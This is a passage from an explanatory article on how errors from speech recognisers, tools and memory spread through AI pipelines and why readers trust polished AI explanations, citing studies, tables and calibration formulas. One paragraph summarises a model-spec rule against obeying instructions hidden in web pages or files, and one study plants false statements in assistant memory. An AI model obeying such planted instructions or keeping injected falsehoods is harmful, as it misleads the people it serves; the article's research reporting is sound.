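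The results may differ partly because the model doesn't always have an independent way to find the answer. GPT-3.5 could redo a short sum, but a model given a wrongly transcribed question can't check it against the audio. That may be why the general warning in the Korean speech experiment helped so little.

Noticing an error also doesn't ensure that a model completes the task. In the shopping tasks, models that noticed a problem succeeded in 65.5% of cases when they called the original tool again, compared with 38.7% when they didn't. Zhang and colleagues then added a step that made three models consider whether each result was trustworthy. All three noticed more errors, but success rates improved only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't improve at all.

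These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be in a cascade. In the shopping benchmark, repeating the original call always returned the correct value. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) warns that when a fault occurs only once, an ordinary retry can look like successful verification. In a cascade, a speech recogniser will often repeat its mistake when it processes the same muffled recording again.

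Ordinary software can check some results before they reach the model, for example by rejecting a negative price. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested such checks on faults taken from real incidents. The checks caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers in labelled fields, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. Most upstream errors that reach a language model in a transcript or scanned page would be inside plausible text.

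### Errors that stay in memory

Some assistants store facts from a conversation and use them in later ones. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, traced what happens when a stored fact is wrong. They built 15-turn conversations, planted a false statement in the assistant's third reply, and followed it for the next 12 turns. They kept only the conversations in which the error had entered the memory, about 120 for each of two small models.

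The false statement could influence later replies if the system saved it or if the user based the next question on it. Xiao and colleagues separated these effects by running each conversation in four versions, with the error in the memory, in the reply that shaped the user's next question, in both, or in neither.

When the error was in both places, it raised the share of next replies containing the false statement by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for OLMo3-7B. By the twelfth turn, the increase had fallen to 4 and 7 points, respectively. But the error often remained in memory after it had disappeared from the conversation, and a direct question could bring it back. This lasting effect came mostly through the memory, with relatively little coming through the user's questions.

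How long an error stayed in memory depended on how the system stored it. One design kept a single running summary and rewrote it after every turn, and the error gradually faded. The other stored each exchange as a separate entry and looked up the three most relevant ones when needed, and the false entry stayed largely intact. Rewriting may also lose old facts, so it isn't necessarily better.

Xiao and colleagues also tried repairing the damage a few turns later, using Qwen and the running summary. They measured how often a direct question still drew out the false statement, compared with a conversation that had never contained it:

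| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | |
| Conversation only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

If an assistant has saved "plumber, Tuesday" and the user writes, "No, Thursday," the assistant may reply correctly but leave the saved note wrong. The researchers' repairs were easier than real ones because they had a clean copy of the memory to restore. A real system would first have to find every entry that came from the mistake, which is much easier if it records the source of each fact. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) warns that a fault at one stage can spread to later ones unless the system keeps such records.

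### What developers ask for

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks Claude to use judgement about tools. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of an unreliable website.

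The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also favor expressing uncertainty over confidently stating something that may be wrong. Under these versions, models should mention doubt when it would affect what the user does, especially if the stakes are high. The main rule about tool outputs concerns instructions hidden in a web page or file, which the model should treat as information and not obey. That rule protects against manipulation, but it doesn't cover whether the model should believe a price or a date in the same file.

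By either standard, a model can reasonably rely on a code tool for arithmetic, but if it works out the correct value and notes the conflict, it shouldn't give the user the tool's number without comment. Yang and colleagues didn't run their main arithmetic test on Claude, so their results can't show how well it follows Anthropic's guidance on programming tools. In the search test, Claude often adopted the altered text, which is harder to reconcile with the request for scepticism, although that text appeared in otherwise ordinary search results.

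### When to defer and when to question

There is a strong case for deferring to a specialist component that is usually right. Suppose a code tool gets 99% of calculations right, a model working alone gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 problems, only the tool will be right on 99 and only the model on 9. A model that kept its own answer whenever the two disagreed would lose 99 correct answers to gain 9. The tool was always wrong in the corrupted runs of the experiments above, so those runs measure how much harm a bad result can do, not whether trusting tools is a bad policy overall.

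A recogniser also had access to the sound. A language model that edits a transcript without the sound can introduce errors, as Gemini did in transcripts that were already correct.

A speech recogniser that is excellent on average may perform poorly beside a busy road, and the language model may have context that the recogniser didn't use. For example, if the rest of a dictation describes a cream for athlete's foot, an opioid is an unlikely prescription.

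Such context is more useful for detecting a wrong word than for recovering the right one. This favours pointing out the problem over silently replacing the word. Too many queries would waste people's time, so the model should save them for errors that could change what someone does. With "oxyconosol", it could keep the word as transcribed, note that it matches no known drug, and ask the doctor to confirm the name.

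## Why readers believe a polished explanation

The grammar and tone of "The plumber comes on Tuesday at three" carry no information about whether the speech recogniser got the day right.

Text written by people often does carry such information. A secretary who didn't quite catch the day might write "Tuesday, I think". Suppose she gets the day right in 80% of her messages, and writes without any sign of hesitation in 80% of the cases where she is right but only 40% of those where she is wrong. The probability that an unhesitating message is right is then

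0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.89.

If a language model writes without hesitation 99% of the time in both cases, the same calculation gives 0.80, the probability the reader could have assumed before reading. A reader who trusts the model's smooth sentence as much as the secretary's is overconfident by nine percentage points.

The language model can also remove warning signs that an earlier stage left visible, as Gemini did when it changed "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin".

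### Ease of reading and familiarity

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people treat this ease as a sign of truth. They asked 229 students to judge whether each of 32 statements was true. Half of the statements were about obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", and all appeared on a white background in colours that were easy or harder to read. The students judged statements in the clearest colours, blue and red, to be true more often than chance, but their judgements were at chance level for green, yellow and light blue.

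The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. If judgements followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen clear statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen faint one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if colour made no difference. The effect may also be unreliable. In two online studies of colour contrast reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), participants read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them.

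Repetition has a larger and better-established effect. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, and the leading explanation is that repetition makes it easier to process. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. By the same bell-curve calculation, that corresponds to about 60%. The effect persists even when people have relevant knowledge or an incentive to be accurate. Ye and colleagues also describe a second explanation, compatible with the first, in which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory.

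A misheard word could put the wrong dose in a consultation note, and a medication list and a later summary could then repeat it. A reader may take the repetition as confirmation, although all three copies come from the same misheard word.

None of this research tested polished writing directly. The experiments varied the colour of the text, which changes how visible the letters are, or repeated statements, which makes the content more familiar. A language model mainly changes the wording and structure. Fluency may well contribute to people's belief in AI text, but these experiments don't show that it is the main cause.

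Trusting fluent statements can be rational. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* uses Bayes' theorem to show that fluency is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements a person has come across are true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* makes a similar case for repetition, using a model in which people judge truth more accurately when they give repeated statements more credence, as long as the source is usually right.

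People can also learn to distrust fluency. In one experiment in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, a learning phase changed how fluency and truth went together, and the usual tendency to believe fluent statements then reversed. Users of AI systems could in principle learn that polish is uninformative, but they would have to find out which polished sentences were wrong, and errors inherited from earlier stages often go undiscovered.

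### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It can occur without fluent text, in response to a warning light or a bare label.

In a classic 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable and others with none. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring. They made errors of omission, missing events that the aid failed to point out, and errors of commission, following its advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

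People who read text produced by a chain of AI stages can make both kinds of error. A clinician who doesn't notice that a note omits a patient's breathlessness makes an error of omission. Someone who stays at home on Tuesday because a reminder gave the wrong day makes an error of commission. The students, however, had accurate instruments in front of them. Readers of AI text often have nothing comparable, so believing a wrong sentence isn't always a sign of bias.

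### What readers can tell from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an AI answer from its explanation alone. They gave 301 adults in the US 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

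The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For the exam questions, they calculated this confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the four options. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

The study measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect.

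| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

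With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own confidence was much more informative. On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This isn't because the researchers selected unusually hard questions. Readers' calibration was best for GPT-4o mini, even though the selected questions were much harder than average for that model, which got 63% right compared with 85% in a larger sample. Calibration was worst for PaLM2, which got about half the questions right in both the selection and the full set.

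In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each response began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain, so they understood the stated doubt. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, but the extra words didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their score for telling them apart (discrimination) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without explanations, a difference that could easily be chance.

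The last column of the table comes from a simulation based on this experiment. No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers kept only the ratings in which wording and confidence happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on those same ratings, so the figures somewhat overstate the benefit. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

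Knowing when to doubt the model didn't help people find the right answer. In the multiple-choice part, participants also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence made no difference to their accuracy, because most of them didn't know the subject well enough to improve on the model's answers.

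Matching a language model's wording to its confidence could do harm in a cascade, where each stage works from the output of the one before. If a transcript is wrong but contains no sign of the error, the model's confidence would be high, and "I am sure" would match it while making the inherited error more convincing.

### Explanations that persuade

People can be less accurate with an explanation than with no help at all. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this using ChatGPT in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and deliberately made them hard to verify. The table shows how often each group was right when ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict and when it did not.

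| Help given | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Participants often wrote that they believed an explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or reasoning were wrong. On ChatGPT's mistakes, participants were 35% accurate with the explanation alone and 43% accurate with the passages as well, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

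Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of sources. They gave 308 US adults eight two-choice questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI called Theta had answered every question, half of them wrongly. Its answers came with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither. Participants then gave their own answers, which agreed with Theta's as follows:

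| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with the bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly. On such questions, the wrong answer tended to seem more plausible.

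Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased it for right answers and reduced it for wrong ones. Explanations also made participants less likely to have a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65.3% of participants had one, but only 27.6% did when the answer came with an explanation. This may be the more serious effect in everyday use, because a follow-up question is one of the few ways to discover a mistake.

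*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) compared different types of explanation. The participants, in five groups of 25, were high-school graduates who knew some maths and science but would struggle with problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

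One group received only the answers. Each of the other groups also received either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, a separately written argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants received | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
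| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text and the one-sided case persuade people without informing them, and that both increase false trust. Their figures support this only weakly. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that received no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with the full reasoning and 43.9% with the one-sided case. People did accept wrong answers more often with the one-sided case than with no explanation, but only by about four percentage points.

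Chance could also easily produce that difference. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so even if all the judgements were independent, two groups could easily differ by up to 14 points with no real effect. Chance could also explain the 11-point gap between the one-sided and two-sided cases.

The two-sided result is more believable because the ChatGPT experiment found a similar effect, with statistically significant differences. Arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow ChatGPT's mistakes, but also less likely to benefit when it was right. Averaged over all the claims, they were less accurate than with the one-sided explanation.

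Participants in the DeepSeek study judged answers less accurately when they considered the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they considered the reasoning unhelpful. An explanation that seems clear is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, although the helpful and unhelpful explanations belonged to different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

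### The cost of checking

Many of these results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. Suppose q is the probability that an answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if

q × d × L > c.

A voicemail summary might have a 5% chance of giving the wrong day, which would lead to an hour's wasted wait. If replaying the message would reveal the error 90% of the time, it is worth spending up to 0.05 × 0.9 × 60 = 2.7 minutes on the check. Replaying a 30-second voicemail is therefore sensible, but searching a 40-minute meeting recording for the same fact is not, unless the mistake would do much more harm than an hour's wait.

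One account holds that explanations reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong output, when they make that output easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the exit. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake.

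The Theta experiment fits this pattern, although it wasn't designed to test it. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, putting the share at about half. Readers could notice this without checking another source. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

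Links took more time to use, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The researchers paid a fixed fee, so participants earned nothing extra for checking. When Theta was wrong and had provided links, participants who opened at least one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Across right and wrong answers, those who opened links spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 for those who didn't. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Kim and colleagues also used real sources that were mostly accurate, and a broken or irrelevant link might give an answer credibility it doesn't deserve.

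Checking is also easier for readers who know the subject, so the people who most need an AI system's help are often the least able to notice its mistakes. In the DeepSeek study, participants who received only the answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time when they had said they knew the solution immediately, but only 46.7% of the time when they had said they couldn't solve the problem.

Explanations also save time. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the Wikipedia passages, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 74% and 73%. Using the explanation made sense for anyone who cared only about average accuracy, but not for claims where a mistake would be serious, because the explanation's errors were much more convincing.

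### When trust is reasonable

Tests of over-reliance usually include many wrong answers because researchers need enough errors to study. Theta and the answers from DeepSeek R1 were right only half the time. Most people would be making a mistake if they were equally suspicious of a much more accurate system.

In one experiment, ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly. Participants who read its explanations and made up their own minds were right less often, so they would have done better by always following it. People who overrode GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on exam questions also made their answers worse on average.

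The Theta figures show how the best design depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose the agreement rates in the table stayed the same but Theta was right 90% of the time:

| Theta's answer came with | Readers' accuracy, Theta right 50% of the time | Readers' accuracy, Theta right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
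| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Showing sources alone works best when Theta is right half the time. When it is right more than about 57% of the time, adding an explanation improves average accuracy, because people accept more of the right answers. Someone who always followed the 90% accurate version would be more accurate than all four groups. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because the agreement rates would probably change if people knew how accurate Theta was.

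Average accuracy is not a sufficient reason to trust an answer, because readers can learn little from it about the particular recording or scan behind that answer. If a medical transcription system gets 98% of sentences right but makes most of its mistakes on drug names, a reader who trusts every sentence equally will be overconfident about the sentences with drug names, which matter most.

### When the mistake comes from an earlier stage

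All of these experiments with AI answers started from written questions, and the researchers counted mistakes in the language model's answers. None varied an error from an earlier stage while keeping the prose constant. The study in which doctors missed faulty drafts of replies to patients used a more realistic task, but it didn't separate errors by stage either.

An analysis by Si and colleagues comes closest to comparing results with and without an upstream error. A search program supplied Wikipedia passages to ChatGPT before it wrote its explanation. ChatGPT's verdict was right 80.4% of the time when the passages contained all the necessary evidence and 67.6% of the time when some was missing. Participants who received passages or explanations were also less accurate when evidence was missing. But the researchers didn't cause the search failures, and the claims affected may have been harder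 anyway. The search failures also left out evidence, whereas a misheard word adds something false.

Inherited errors are likely to be harder to notice than many of a language model's own. A model that makes a mistake while writing may leave the right information nearby in the text, as Theta did with the population of Brazil. An inherited error exists before the model starts writing, so the model can build a consistent explanation around it, as with the misread boiler gauge. The reader then doesn't see contradictions like those that reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers.

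Links to sources may do less to help readers catch an error that is already in the source. A link to a faulty transcript could make the reader more confident in the mistake, and listening to the recording usually takes longer than reading the transcript. These problems matter less for a reader who remembers the original conversation.

An experiment on this would need to give some readers more than the final text. Two groups who see only the same sentence can't tell whether the recogniser transcribed the recording correctly, so their average belief should be the same. A more useful design would use the same reminder, "The plumber comes on Tuesday at three", for a recording that says Tuesday and one that says Thursday. With the Thursday recording, the error could come from the recogniser, with "Tuesday" in the transcript, or from the language model, with "Thursday" in the transcript. Some readers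 would get only the reminder, some could open the transcript, and some could play the recording. This would measure how often people check, and whether a faulty transcript makes them more confident in a wrong answer than no transcript does.

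## Passing doubt from one component to the next

Before an app can tell a user that the speech recogniser was unsure of the day in a reminder, four things have to happen:

1. The recogniser estimates how likely each word is to be right.
2. The developer calibrates the estimates.
3. The interface carries the estimates along with the words.
4. The language model uses them, for example by asking the speaker to confirm the day.

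If any of these fails, the user gets "The plumber comes on Tuesday at three" with no sign of doubt.

### Estimating confidence

The simplest estimate is the probability that the recogniser gave to its chosen word. Another uses entropy, which measures how widely the recogniser spread its probability over all the options. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, give one version:

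confidence = 1 + (1/ln V) × Σ p ln p,

where V is the number of options and p is the probability of each. The score is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all the options are equally likely. Suppose there are four options and the top one has a probability of 0.7. If a single rival has the other 0.3, the score is 0.56. If three rivals share it equally, the score is 0.32.

Recognisers usually build words from smaller pieces, so the developer also has to choose how to combine the pieces' scores. If a word's three pieces score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, averaging gives the word 0.77, taking the lowest gives 0.5, and multiplying gives about 0.4. A word score of 0.5 therefore means different things under different methods.

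*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) compared the confidence scores that nine speech recognisers gave to individual words in 90 English recordings. For each transcript, the study found the cut-off that best separated right words from wrong ones. The average cut-off ranged from 0.55 for AssemblyAI to 0.94 for Google. Google's recogniser had a word error rate of 24% and an average confidence of 0.94, while AssemblyAI's had an error rate of 6% and an average confidence of 0.92. A system that ran both and kept the transcript with the higher average confidence would often choose the worse one.

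Even with the best cut-offs, only 41% to 55% of the words that scored below them were wrong, and 36% to 64% of the wrong words scored below them. These figures overstate how well the scores identify errors in practice, because finding the best cut-off for a transcript requires the correct transcript.

The calculation also left out 7,489 words that the recognisers had missed entirely, because a missing word has no score. If a patient says "I don't see that rash" and the recogniser drops "don't", the remaining words can all have high scores because they were recognised correctly.

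Scores from a single recogniser can also vary for reasons that have little to do with the words. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that the scores changed with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance.

### Calibrating the estimates

The expected calibration error, the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy, depends on how the developer groups the words. For n words sorted into M bins by confidence, it is

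ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of words in bin m, and the other two terms are that bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a recogniser gives 100 words a score of 0.9 and another 100 a score of 0.7, and gets 80 right in each group. With a bin for each group, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in both bins, so the calibration error is 0.10. With one bin for all 200 words, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.8, so the error is zero. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that the choice of bins can change which method looks best. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right word and 0 for a wrong one. For these 200 words it is 0.17.

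The developer can correct the scores by replacing each one with the accuracy observed at that score on checked transcripts. In this example, 0.9 and 0.7 would both become 0.8, because the observed accuracy was 80% at both scores.

A correction for overconfidence learned from quiet recordings may not work on recordings from a busy road. According to Kuhn and colleagues, overconfidence on unfamiliar input is hard to remove and may be an inherent limitation of neural networks.

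### What each interface preserves

In the muffled voicemail, the recogniser gave "I can't come at three" a probability of 0.40, "I can come at three" 0.35 and "I'll come at three" 0.25. It could pass this on in several forms:

| Format | What the language model receives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | I can't come at three | Any sign of doubt |
| Per-word scores | I (0.75) can't (0.40) come (1.0) at (1.0) three (1.0) | The other wordings |
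| List of sentences | The three wordings, with their probabilities | Wordings outside the list |
| Word alternatives | I/I'll can't/can come at three | Which words belong together |
| Marked span | I (doubtful: can't) come at three | The degree of doubt and the other wordings |
| Conformal set | "I can't come at three" or "I can come at three" | Which wording is likelier |

Only the list with probabilities lets a later stage average over the hypotheses and find that "yes" is the more likely answer. It also takes the most space, because a long recording with several doubtful words has many possible combinations.

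Word alternatives are more compact, but they allow nonsense such as "I'll can't come". They also can't show that a word may be absent, as "can't" is in "I'll come at three". Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested the format on language models and acknowledge this limitation in *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*.

### Conformal prediction sets

A conformal prediction set contains every answer plausible enough to meet a chosen standard. To build one, developers usually start with cases whose right answer is known. Suppose a developer has 99 checked voicemails and wants the set to contain the right wording 90% of the time.

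For each checked voicemail, the developer calculates the "surprise", which is 1 minus the probability that the recogniser assigned to the right wording. The developer sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and an allowed error rate of α, the cut-off is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the cut-off is 0.70, the set for a new voicemail contains every wording with a surprise of 0.70 or less, or a probability of at least 0.30. For the muffled voicemail, the set contains "I can't come at three" and "I can come at three". These imply opposite answers, so the language model should ask or say that it can't tell.

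The 90% figure holds if the new voicemail comes from the same source as the checked ones, so that their order carries no information. The new voicemail's surprise is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the voicemails, so at least 90% of the time it is among the lowest 90 and within the cut-off.

The sets contain the right wording as often as promised even if the recogniser's scores are badly calibrated, but poor scores make them larger or less useful.

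However, the guarantee is an average over all voicemails. If 80% of voicemails are clear and their sets contain the right wording 98% of the time, the sets for the noisy 20% could contain it only 58% of the time and the overall figure would still be 90%. The sets are also drawn from the recogniser's shortlists, so if more than 10% of the shortlists lack the right wording, no cut-off can reach 90%.

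Lin and colleagues add that the condition about order fails when each step depends on the ones before it, as in a chain of AI components, so a guarantee for the transcript doesn't automatically extend to the reply.

### Do language models use scores and alternatives?

Hernandez and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B to correct transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease, whose speech can be slurred. One version received a score with each word. For example, it got "how (1.00) many (0.85) rafelles (0.61)" and had to write "how many refills". They compared it with a version that received no scores, and with a rule that called on the corrector only if some word's score was below a cut-off. The table gives the word error rates:

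| Recordings | No correction | Correction without scores | Correction only below the cut-off | Scores in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, shared material | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 4.95% |
| Parkinson's, individual material | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.48% |
| Other speech disorders | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

On the third set, correction without scores almost doubled the error rate, and the scores prevented this. In one case, the model without scores changed the correct word "teased" to "asked", which was far more common in its training data. The model with scores left "teased" alone because the word had a score of 0.99.

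But the scores barely helped the model repair errors. On the third set, the model using them was only a quarter of a point better than no correction, and the simple cut-off rule did almost as well. On the shared material, where the model had probably trained on many of the same sentences, the scores didn't help at all.

The table gives the best results among several cut-offs and several formulas for calculating the scores, and the choice of formula mattered a great deal. When Hernandez and colleagues corrected Whisper's transcripts of the third set, the error rate ranged from 8.51% to 15.40% depending on the formula. Without correction it was 8.64%, so a bad choice would have made the transcripts much worse.

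Everson and colleagues tested word alternatives on language models with no special training. The models answered 4,800 spoken questions about written passages whose text was always correct. The table shows how often GPT-3.5's answer exactly matched the right one. In every row with alternatives, the prompt explained the notation.

| Form of the question | No worked example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
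| Top hypothesis | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| All word alternatives | 31.0% | 44.1% |
| Alternatives with a probability of at least 0.3 | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Correct transcript | 42.5% | 47.9% |

Seeing the recogniser's alternative words helped GPT-3.5 slightly when the prompt included a worked example, but made its answers worse when it didn't. In one question, the recogniser had written "one was his article published" instead of "when". Given both words, GPT-3.5 found the right year. When more than about 70% of the words were wrong, GPT-3.5 did better with only the recogniser's top hypothesis, because many of the alternatives were wrong too. A smaller model, BLOOMZ-3B, did worse with alternatives even with an example.

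Training can help a model use a speech recognizer's alternative transcripts. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty* (2023), from Apple, reports that lists of candidate sentences worked better than the top candidate alone for detecting whether someone was talking to a device and for spotting keywords. These models are old, and current ones are probably better at reading unfamiliar notation, but a developer should still test the exact format and model together before assuming that the extra information helps.

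### How the meaning of a doubt can shift

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead if a later component misunderstands what it refers to. In their April 2026 account, Xia and colleagues separate this problem from estimating the score, correcting its size and explaining it to a person. They describe a statement of doubt with six fields, written as

u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩.

Here s is the signal, o is what the doubt is about, d is what the system or a person uses it for, r is where it appears, a is whose doubt it is, and c is who or what acts on it. The paper's own example is an office assistant that answers questions about company policy. The table applies the fields to a reminder in which the recogniser gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.55 and "Thursday" 0.45.

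| Field | Inside the recogniser | In the app's records | On the user's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.55 | "Low confidence" | "Please check the day" |
| About | The word "Tuesday" | The transcript | Whether the user can rely on the reminder |
| Used for | Choosing a word | Deciding whether to ask | Deciding whether to check |
| Appears in | The recogniser's calculations | Stored data | The message |
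| Whose doubt | The recogniser's | The recogniser's | The app's |
| Acted on by | The recogniser | The app | The user |

Some of these changes are necessary, since few users could do much with "0.55", but others distort the meaning. If the language model treats "low confidence" as "probably wrong", it may change the day to Thursday, even though Tuesday is still more likely. Xia and colleagues call this semantic drift.

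Object drift occurs when a component treats doubt about one thing as doubt about another. Suppose the transcript has eight words, of which seven score 0.99 and "Tuesday" scores 0.55. A later component might treat the average, 0.94, as a 94% chance that the reminder is right, but the reminder is no more likely to be right than the word "Tuesday".

A score can also be used for a task it isn't good enough for, which Xia and colleagues call role mismatch. A rough score may be adequate for deciding which words a person should check first, but it could do harm if the app used it to decide which reminders to send without any check.

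The reader may also misunderstand whose doubt it is. "The plumber may be coming on Tuesday" suggests that the plumber hasn't decided. "The recording was unclear, and the day may be Tuesday or Thursday" makes it clear that the doubt comes from the recording.

Xia and colleagues also identify a trade-off in designing interfaces. A single number is easy to pass on but carries little information about what it covers. A list or a range carries more, but the next component must be able to interpret it. Xia and colleagues review other work, so they don't measure how often meanings shift in practice. Their review is most useful as a checklist for a developer who has to specify what a score means before another component uses it.

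### Asking a question that fits the error

A low confidence score doesn't show what caused it, and the right response depends on the cause. If a slamming door hid a word, the speaker can repeat it. If the recogniser's training didn't cover a surname, repeating it will probably produce the same mistake, so it is better to ask for the spelling.

*Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) describes a spoken-dialogue system designed to distinguish three kinds of speech-recognition problem. It adds small detectors to an existing recogniser that read the recogniser's internal states. One is for words that were hard to make out, one is for words that were clear but unfamiliar to the recogniser, and one is for sound that the recogniser left out of the transcript.

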